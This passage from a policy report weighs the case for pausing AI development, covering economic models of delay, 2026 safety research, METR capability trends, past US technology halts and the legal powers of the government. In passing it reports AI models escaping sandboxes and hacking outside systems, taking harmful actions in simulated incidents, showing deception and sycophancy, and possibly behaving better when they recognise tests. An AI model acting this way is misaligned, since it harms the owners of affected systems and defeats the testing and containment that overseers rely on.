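Jones's cutoffs are also based on a choice between using AI and never using it. He notes that a delay might be better if safety research could lower the risk first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, added the option of pausing to the model. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had kept the program from finding the best overall answer, and that after the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. Readers can easily read too much into models whose results can change like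 that.

### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Suppose that another 100 billion people would be born if humanity survived, which would take about 750 years at today's birth rate. If their lives count as much as those of people alive now, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives. Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would then break even by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points. With a trillion future people, the figure would be 0.006 points.

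A short delay would make little difference to people born far in the future. Someone born in 2200 would get the same cures whether researchers found them in 2035 or 2036. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays in technology could be justified, from the standpoint of everyone who might ever live, if they made extinction less likely.

In one of Jones's cases, though, giving much more weight to the future raises the highest acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. That case assumes risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption and half the death rate, and it again compares using AI with never using it. Future generations would lose a great deal if nobody ever built AI, but hardly anything if somebody built it a year later.

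However, waiting might also be dangerous. Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance each year of ending from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and advanced AI would remove that danger. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, no matter how many future people we count. Someone who cares deeply about the future could therefore still want to hurry if they expect such threats to grow.

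Some people reject this way of counting because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. They would go back to the 0.76-point threshold, or to a lower one if they thought people alive now cared about humanity's future for its own sake.

### Learning about harm before it spreads

Most harms from AI would fall well short of extinction, and a delay might help people find out how serious these harms were. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that adopt it will not be able to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they hurt students.

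In the model, every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with industries where it could do the least harm, and then speed up. In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and leaves half the industries that adopted the technology unable to go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

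Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When they assume instead that the damage is small compared with the benefits, a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

In the model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on using the technology would correct this, but the right tax would differ by industry, and a government might not know enough to set it. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the industries where it is most dangerous until people were more confident that it was safe. This is close to what the institutions-first camp wants. The model gives weaker support for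 halting the training of new AI systems, because it is about where people use a technology and not who develops it.

It also gives little support for a short pause. With their numbers, one quiet year would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 20% to about 19%, and 20 quiet years would lower it to about 8%.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that people often learn about a technology's harms only by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this can reverse the advice to wait. Suppose an AI system produces benefits worth 1 each year and has a 60% chance of also doing damage worth 2. Using it everywhere for a year has an expected value of 1 − (0.6 × 2) = −0.2. But people also learn during that year whether the system is harmful, and they can continue only if it is safe. That gives them a 40% chance of gaining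 another 1 the next year, so the two years together are worth −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. In this example, a government should try the system even though it expects the first year to do more harm than good.

If people could not stop using the system, the second year would also be worth −0.2, for a total loss of 0.4. Gans's argument therefore works well for a customer service chatbot that a company can switch off, but badly for an AI that might escape or help someone make a virus.

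### Whether time makes AI safer

These models assume that safety research progresses at some rate, or not at all, and calculate what follows, so they don't show that the research works. Several studies from 2026 give a rough idea of what researchers can achieve with more time.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This suggests that even a few months could be enough to fix many known problems. But the models were small, and researchers had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it, whereas pause advocates worry most about failures that nobody has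 thought to measure.

A remedy also has to work in situations that developers didn't train for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model at Anthropic to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but did not help in separate audits. A company in a hurry could easily choose that last method and believe it had solved the problem. Even the better methods have limits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly."

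Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI is much less help with that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, guessing could come close to 60%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

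METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model quickly at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

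This difference is one of the better reasons to slow down. If AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, but people still have to judge whether those models are safe, each new model gets less human attention than the last. A slower pace would give people more time to evaluate each one. The opposing argument is that future models may become good judges of safety research, so delaying them would also delay progress on safety. The TASTE results don't support that prediction so far, though 92 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

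Safety can also improve without a pause. Anthropic kept developing models after the summer incidents. In its simulation of those incidents, the newer models were much less likely than Mythos 5 to take a severely harmful action, though they were still far from safe.

### How much progress a 90-day wait gives up

METR's *time horizon* can be used to estimate how much progress is lost by waiting. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

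If a wait stopped all progress, the time horizon at the end of it would be smaller than it would otherwise have been by a factor of

2^(months waited ÷ 3.6).

A 60-day wait would forgo a roughly 1.5-fold increase in the best model's time horizon, and a 90-day wait a roughly 1.8-fold increase. After 90 days, the horizon would still be 27 hours instead of about 48. A full year's wait would forgo about a tenfold increase.

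These figures are only a rough guide, partly because a company could continue research with older models during the wait and would therefore lose less than they imply. The doubling time has also changed. METR's original measurements showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate a 90-day wait would forgo only a 1.3-fold increase.

The pace of AI progress could change again. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He now thinks that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but that shortages could still slow progress later. Waiting would give up more than the current trend implies if progress sped up, and less if shortages slowed it.

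The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

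A model that can do tasks 1.8 times as long is not necessarily 1.8 times as useful or as dangerous. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, so doing them well is little evidence that a model can find a drug. One more doubling might allow a model to run a cyberattack from start to finish but make no difference to cancer patients, or the reverse.

### When delay is wasted or harmful

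A company can obey a waiting rule without running any safety tests. It could spend the 90 days designing its next model and start training on day 91. The wait would then give up some progress and leave the risk about the same. In Bostrom's model, when safety doesn't improve, the best choice is to launch at once or never, not after a temporary delay.

A wait would be more useful if its length depended on what testers found. Bostrom compared a fixed delay with a policy of testing the system repeatedly and launching when the results were good enough. In one of his scenarios, testing doubled the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the wait by two years and raised the risk slightly, because developers could launch early when the system kept passing. The policy was better than the fixed delay in both cases. A regulator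 could do the same by making 60 days the minimum and requiring specific test results before the wait ended. This would work only if models could not recognize the tests and behave better during them.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could make things worse. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when they needed to. If a pause exempted national security, the most advanced work could move to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Companies could spend their time on paperwork that did nothing to reduce the real dangers. A long pause would also expose people to the dangers of existing AI for longer, without the help that better systems might provide, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

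These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and most of them apply more to a long government moratorium than to a short wait after each new model. Bostrom thinks a pause is least risky when the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new agency and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so it would probably be brief unless the competitor agreed to stop too.

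Pausing late is also difficult in practice because someone has to recognize the right moment. At METR's current rate, a company that noticed three months late would stop with a model that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as intended.

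## How the United States has halted or pressed on with technologies before

Models of waiting assume that someone can stop a technology and restart it at the right time. Americans have tried this before, with mixed results. Five cases between 1946 and 2017 allow a comparison of who decided, what stopped, what ended the halt, what rivals did and how people judge the result now.

### Atomic energy, 1946

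After Hiroshima, Congress admitted in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the social and economic effects of civilian use of atomic energy "cannot now be determined." The Truman administration had first supported a War Department bill that would have kept the military in charge. Congress instead passed a bill that gave the whole program to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that this bill began as an expression of the views of the Manhattan Project's scientists.

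Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers, to oversee the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed." Much of its power came from information that other members of Congress did not have. Senator Stuart Symington served for years on the Armed Services Committee but did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had until he joined the joint committee in 1971.

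Civilian control did not slow the weapons program. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The act barred private companies from owning reactors until Congress lifted the restriction in 1954. From late 1949 the joint committee pushed a more cautious commission to expand its programs, and one observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. By the 1970s critics thought the committee was too close to the industry it oversaw, and the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

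This history is awkward for Slotkin, who wants a similar committee for AI. The original committee was powerful largely because its members agreed on the goal of building more. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that Congress could recreate it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which the committee had used to block executive decisions. Most members of Congress also deferred to the committee because they knew and cared little about atomic energy, whereas many members today already have strong opinions about AI.

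### The supersonic airliner, 1971

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the government to helping build a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France were already developing Concorde. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and Boeing won the contract. Opponents objected to the expense, the sonic booms and, later, possible damage to the ozone layer. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to test how people would react to the booms, causing 1,253 of them in about six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them.

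In March 1971 both chambers of Congress voted to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, although President Richard Nixon supported the project. The Senate vote was 51 to 46. Congress set no condition for resuming the funding and did not forbid Boeing to continue with its own money, but the project was too expensive for private investors.

Supporters had warned that America would lose its lead in aviation. Its rivals went ahead, but they gained little. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service, and Britain and France never recovered their development costs. Meanwhile, Boeing sold large numbers of slower jets.

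The cancellation looks like a sound commercial decision. Two years later, regulators made a more debatable one when they banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Companies developing quieter aircraft blame the ban for holding the technology back, and Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The airliner shows that a country can leave a race without suffering for it, but losing money on an airplane is very different from falling behind in a technology that might decide a war.

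### The scientists' moratorium, 1974–75

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could spread a dangerous gene. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiments. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

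The moratorium was not legally binding, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide whether to end it.

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from the lowest, where researchers would wear lab coats and not eat at the bench, to the highest, where they would work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. The scientists also wanted to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer the riskiest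 experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on these ideas.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the result a "remarkable success story" and say that early fears were greatly overstated. Other Western countries mostly cooperated and wrote their own guidelines. West Germany's research ministry also wanted a law, but research organizations defeated it in 1980, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

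The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and much less on deliberate misuse. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering, and an agreement among scientists who trusted one another did nothing to stop it.

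### Cambridge asks its residents, 1976–77

The people at Asilomar were mostly scientists deciding about their own work, but in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the people who lived near the laboratories also got to decide.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at containment level P3, the second highest on the federal scale. It advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA, as Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In June 1976, another newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing.

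Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee that there was no risk, and none could. David Clem, a city councilor, decided he could not judge the science, so he looked at who had written the safety rules. He told Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organizer, that people with a vested interest in an activity should not both promote and regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the laboratory, said that choosing a pipette was a scientific question but choosing whether to do the research was "a social policy issue." Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) includes recordings of these exchanges.

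Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA research in the city for two years. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, replied that this would stop nearly every experiment in his department, including many that nobody considered dangerous. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt limited to experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a board to study the risks.

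James Sullivan, Cambridge's city manager, explained in a letter that August how he had chosen the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the danger and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. Instead, he asked residents from different occupations and neighborhoods to serve.

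Nine people joined the board, though later accounts put the number at seven or eight. They included a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and a businessman who had been mayor. None of them did biological research. But an official had picked the members and several worked in health care, so the board was hardly a cross section of the city. One member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had helped start the controversy.

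Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. Its members could request laboratory plans and reports from Harvard and MIT, hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, and take questions from residents. They met twice a week for more than four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They ran the review like a trial, with scientists arguing each side, and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt."

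**What they recommended.** In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions:

- P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survived outside the laboratory.
- Laboratories had to monitor their workers' health and check whether altered organisms survived or escaped.
- The rules would cover privately funded research, which the federal guidelines did not.

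The board did not address the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered beyond its charge. In February the council adopted almost all of the board's recommendations. The resulting law also banned P4 research and created a permanent city committee to oversee the rest. The halt was extended twice and lasted about seven months.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Meselson's only reservation was that the rule about weakened bacteria was unusually strict, and that he thought the precautions would be enough even for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said the rule added one more precaution with little trouble for researchers. Earning that praise was impressive for people who had known almost nothing about the subject six months earlier. It does not prove that they understood the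 science as well as the specialists did, since they largely endorsed rules that specialists had written.

Some research moved elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT and in New York, and Walter Gilbert, who was trying to make bacteria produce insulin, took some of his experiments to a British military laboratory. Genentech, a California company, produced human insulin first, in 1978. The halt itself harmed Harvard's research less than its scientists had feared, because the university's new laboratory was not ready. By the time the laboratory was ready, the federal rules had loosened so much that Harvard turned it into offices.

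Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centers of biotechnology. Biogen, one of the first companies to arrive, considered neighboring cities but worried about the rules they might adopt. In internal documents that Scheffler found, an executive wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought." Biogen accepted inspections and fees but objected to annual permit reviews, which would have let the city shut down an expensive plant at any time. When another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in neighboring Somerville, which had no rules, about 200 residents turned out and the city refused a permit. The company eventually settled in Cambridge.

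In interviews for GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), Clem and the Biogen cofounder Phillip Sharp credit the early rules for the boom. Both also profited from the boom, Clem as a real estate developer. They are probably right that clear rules helped, but Biogen's advisers said the company had to be near Harvard or MIT, and the industry also grew quickly in California under looser rules. The safer conclusion is that the rules did not drive companies away.

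The residents also raised questions that specialists had overlooked. When the board met again in 1980 to consider Biogen's plans, it learned that many nearby buildings used leaky wooden sewer pipes more than a century old. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before putting it into the sewer. Cambridge Day (2026) reports no known public health crises linked to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since the hearings.

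### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious, usually to learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported that they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH building.

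That October, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing proposed experiments one at a time. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on throughout.

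This is the least settled of the five cases. Some virologists think the pause delayed useful work on vaccines and surveillance, while critics of the research think the government resumed funding with too little oversight. Covid made the dispute much more bitter, because some US intelligence agencies think the pandemic began with a laboratory accident and others disagree. In May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until new rules were ready, an approach he rejects for AI.

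### The five decisions compared

| Decision | Who decided | What stopped | What ended the halt | What rivals did | How people judge it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Congress | Military control and private reactors; weapons work continued | A 1954 law allowing private reactors | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Civilian control lasted, but its overseers became promoters |
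| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Congress | Federal funding | Nothing; the program ended | Britain, France and the Soviet Union built airliners that lost money | Sound commercially |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists | Two kinds of experiments | Agreement on containment | Western scientists joined; the Soviet Union secretly pursued weapons | Mostly a success, though it neglected misuse |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council, advised by residents | P3 and P4 experiments | The board's report and a city law | Laboratories elsewhere continued | A success, even to many early critics |
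| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | White House | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | A new review process | Foreign laboratories could continue | Still disputed |

The halts that ended well were narrow in scope and came with a task to finish. Cambridge's board, for example, had to decide whether one kind of laboratory was safe enough for one city. A pause on all advanced AI would be much broader, although a 90-day wait after each new model would be closer to Cambridge's approach. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and these are well known partly because they were unusual.

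### Where AI differs

AI differs from these earlier technologies partly in how it is funded. Congress could end the airliner by refusing to pay for it, and the White House could pause virus research by withholding grants. Neither method would do much to AI companies, which raise their money privately. Paul Berg, who led the 1974 moratorium, wrote in 2008 that it had worked partly because most of the scientists were at public institutions and could speak freely. He doubted that the approach would work as well once many biologists worked for companies. His point applies even more strongly to AI researchers, many of whom own shares in their employers.

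Private funding makes a voluntary moratorium less likely to last, but it doesn't prevent a government from passing a law. In Scheffler's history of Cambridge, the city's rules bound private companies, and those companies accepted them. But Biogen had a strong reason to stay near two universities, whereas an AI company could more easily build its next data center in another state. A single city would therefore have much less influence over an AI company.

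AI also moves faster. At the rate METR currently estimates, the length of task a model can handle would grow almost fourfold in the seven months that Cambridge took. If a board spent that long studying one model, the model would be outdated by the time the board reached a decision. This is a serious objection to study while development continues, but a weaker one to study during a halt. Cambridge's board had time to learn because the disputed experiments had stopped.

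The strongest argument against relying on these precedents is AI's military value. Amodei and Trump disagree about slowing down, but both refuse to let authoritarian rivals get ahead. In 1946, likewise, the United States never considered giving up the bomb while others built one. The best counterexample is Nixon's decision in 1969 to end America's biological weapons program before any treaty required it. But he still had nuclear weapons, and his advisers doubted that biological weapons were very useful. The Soviet Union later signed the treaty banning them and violated it. If advanced AI turns out to be as useful in war as its promoters expect, a halt would need far better inspection than that treaty had.

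Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, but recombinant DNA techniques also spread quickly, because laboratories shared the necessary enzymes and a graduate student could learn to use them. Training a new frontier model is more like making a nuclear bomb, because it requires scarce chips, much as a bomb requires uranium or plutonium that governments can track.

A halt is easier when few developers are involved, and only a handful of companies can train frontier models, far fewer than the laboratories that observed the 1974 moratorium. But if a long halt did not cover their rivals, more companies would become able to train such models.

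Katja Grace, who includes the recombinant DNA moratorium among her examples of technological restraint, does not think such differences make the comparison useless. Luis Campos, a historian who helped create a play about the Cambridge hearings, told GBH News that the question of how to develop technology responsibly is as relevant as ever. Both are right that restraint is possible. The Cambridge case is also good evidence that ordinary people can study a technical dispute without panicking or simply siding with the loudest expert.

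These cases are much weaker evidence that a halt would make AI safe. Biologists had a promising safeguard to work on, a strain of bacteria that would die if it escaped, and they could test whether it died. They also had decades of experience containing germs. AI developers have sandboxes, but OpenAI's models escaped theirs in 2026, and nobody has built a capable model that reliably stops working when it escapes.

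## Who can speed up or slow down AI under American law

Several actors can affect the pace of AI, but most of their powers work better for speeding it up than for slowing it down. No federal law requires companies to get permission before they train or release a model, and nobody can halt frontier AI as easily as Congress stopped the supersonic airliner or Cambridge's city council stopped research in the city's laboratories.

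| Actor | What it can do alone | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| President | Direct agencies, choose what the government buys, control exports, use emergency laws already on the books | Creating new duties for companies, which takes an act of Congress |
| Congress | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, set up committees | Passing a law, which takes the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers |
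| States | Regulate companies that do business there | Keeping those laws if Congress decides to override them |
| Cities and counties | Refuse or delay permission to build data centers | Anything that concerns the models themselves |
| Federal courts | Block unlawful government action, award damages against companies | Someone to bring a case |
| Companies | Slow or stop their own work | Agreeing on limits with competitors, which may require protection from antitrust law |

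### What a president can order

The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but the order binds a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the president power over that company. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting supplies for the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so.

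Trump could revoke Biden's reporting rule, offer federal land for data centers and speed up permits just by instructing his own agencies. To stop OpenAI from training a model, he would need a law to rely on, and existing laws are poorly suited to that purpose.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from companies, put government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate scarce materials for national defense. Biden based his safety-test reporting rule on it. Congress wrote the act mainly to increase American production, so a court might doubt that it lets a president order companies to produce less. A president could try instead to allocate scarce chips to defense work, which would leave fewer for training new models, but no president has used the act that way.

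The broadest emergency law available to a president is a poor fit for controlling domestic AI development. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders recently declared a national emergency over AI. A senator's declaration has no legal effect, but a president's would make available powers in more than a hundred statutes. The broadest of these, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers threats that come largely from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest. An American company training a model in Texas fits neither description well. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that the act does not authorize tariffs.

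Export law is a stronger tool. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends advanced chips abroad, and in January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule extending this requirement to the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule. Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen without a green card as an export, even inside the United States. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a strict rule could badly disrupt work on a new model. Such a rule would be a clumsy way to slow research, but companies would find it hard to overturn because Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

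A president can also ask AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. This summer, the White House persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 without any new law. Companies that want government contracts, permits and favorable chip rules have good reasons to comply, but they can stop when those reasons weaken.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, were not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

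1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

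The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, which is that executives can ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, staff with a warning like that could take it to the board. But if the board committee did nothing, no law would require the company to hold the model back.

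The accord is not legally binding, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Federal Trade Commission can still sue companies for deceiving the public, so it could have a case against a company that promised outside audits and never arranged them. But the commission would have to choose to sue under a president who says AI companies should police themselves.

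None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start."

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and he asked Congress to write the new term into law. If Congress agreed, a later bill that banned superintelligence without defining it could apply to all artificial intelligence, including spam filters.

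### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hardest test of the government's power as a customer was a dispute over military use of AI. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

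On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defense.

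Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

**In California**, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) concludes that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier.

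A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, allowing the government to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

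The two judges disagree about whether the government's fear was genuine, but both rulings can be in effect at the same time. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, while Lin's order blocks the wider government ban and the contractor boycott.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also unresolved in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S.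 Department of War*.

Neither court ruled on how fast a company may develop AI. But if Lin's reasoning survives, it would also limit a president who wanted to slow development. That president could choose to buy AI only from companies that slowed down, but could not tell every defense contractor to boycott the ones that refused. The boycott was the stronger of these two measures. Anthropic said that reinstating all the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

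### What Congress is considering

Congress could do much more than a president because it can create new duties for every company. It has considered several ways to do this but adopted none.

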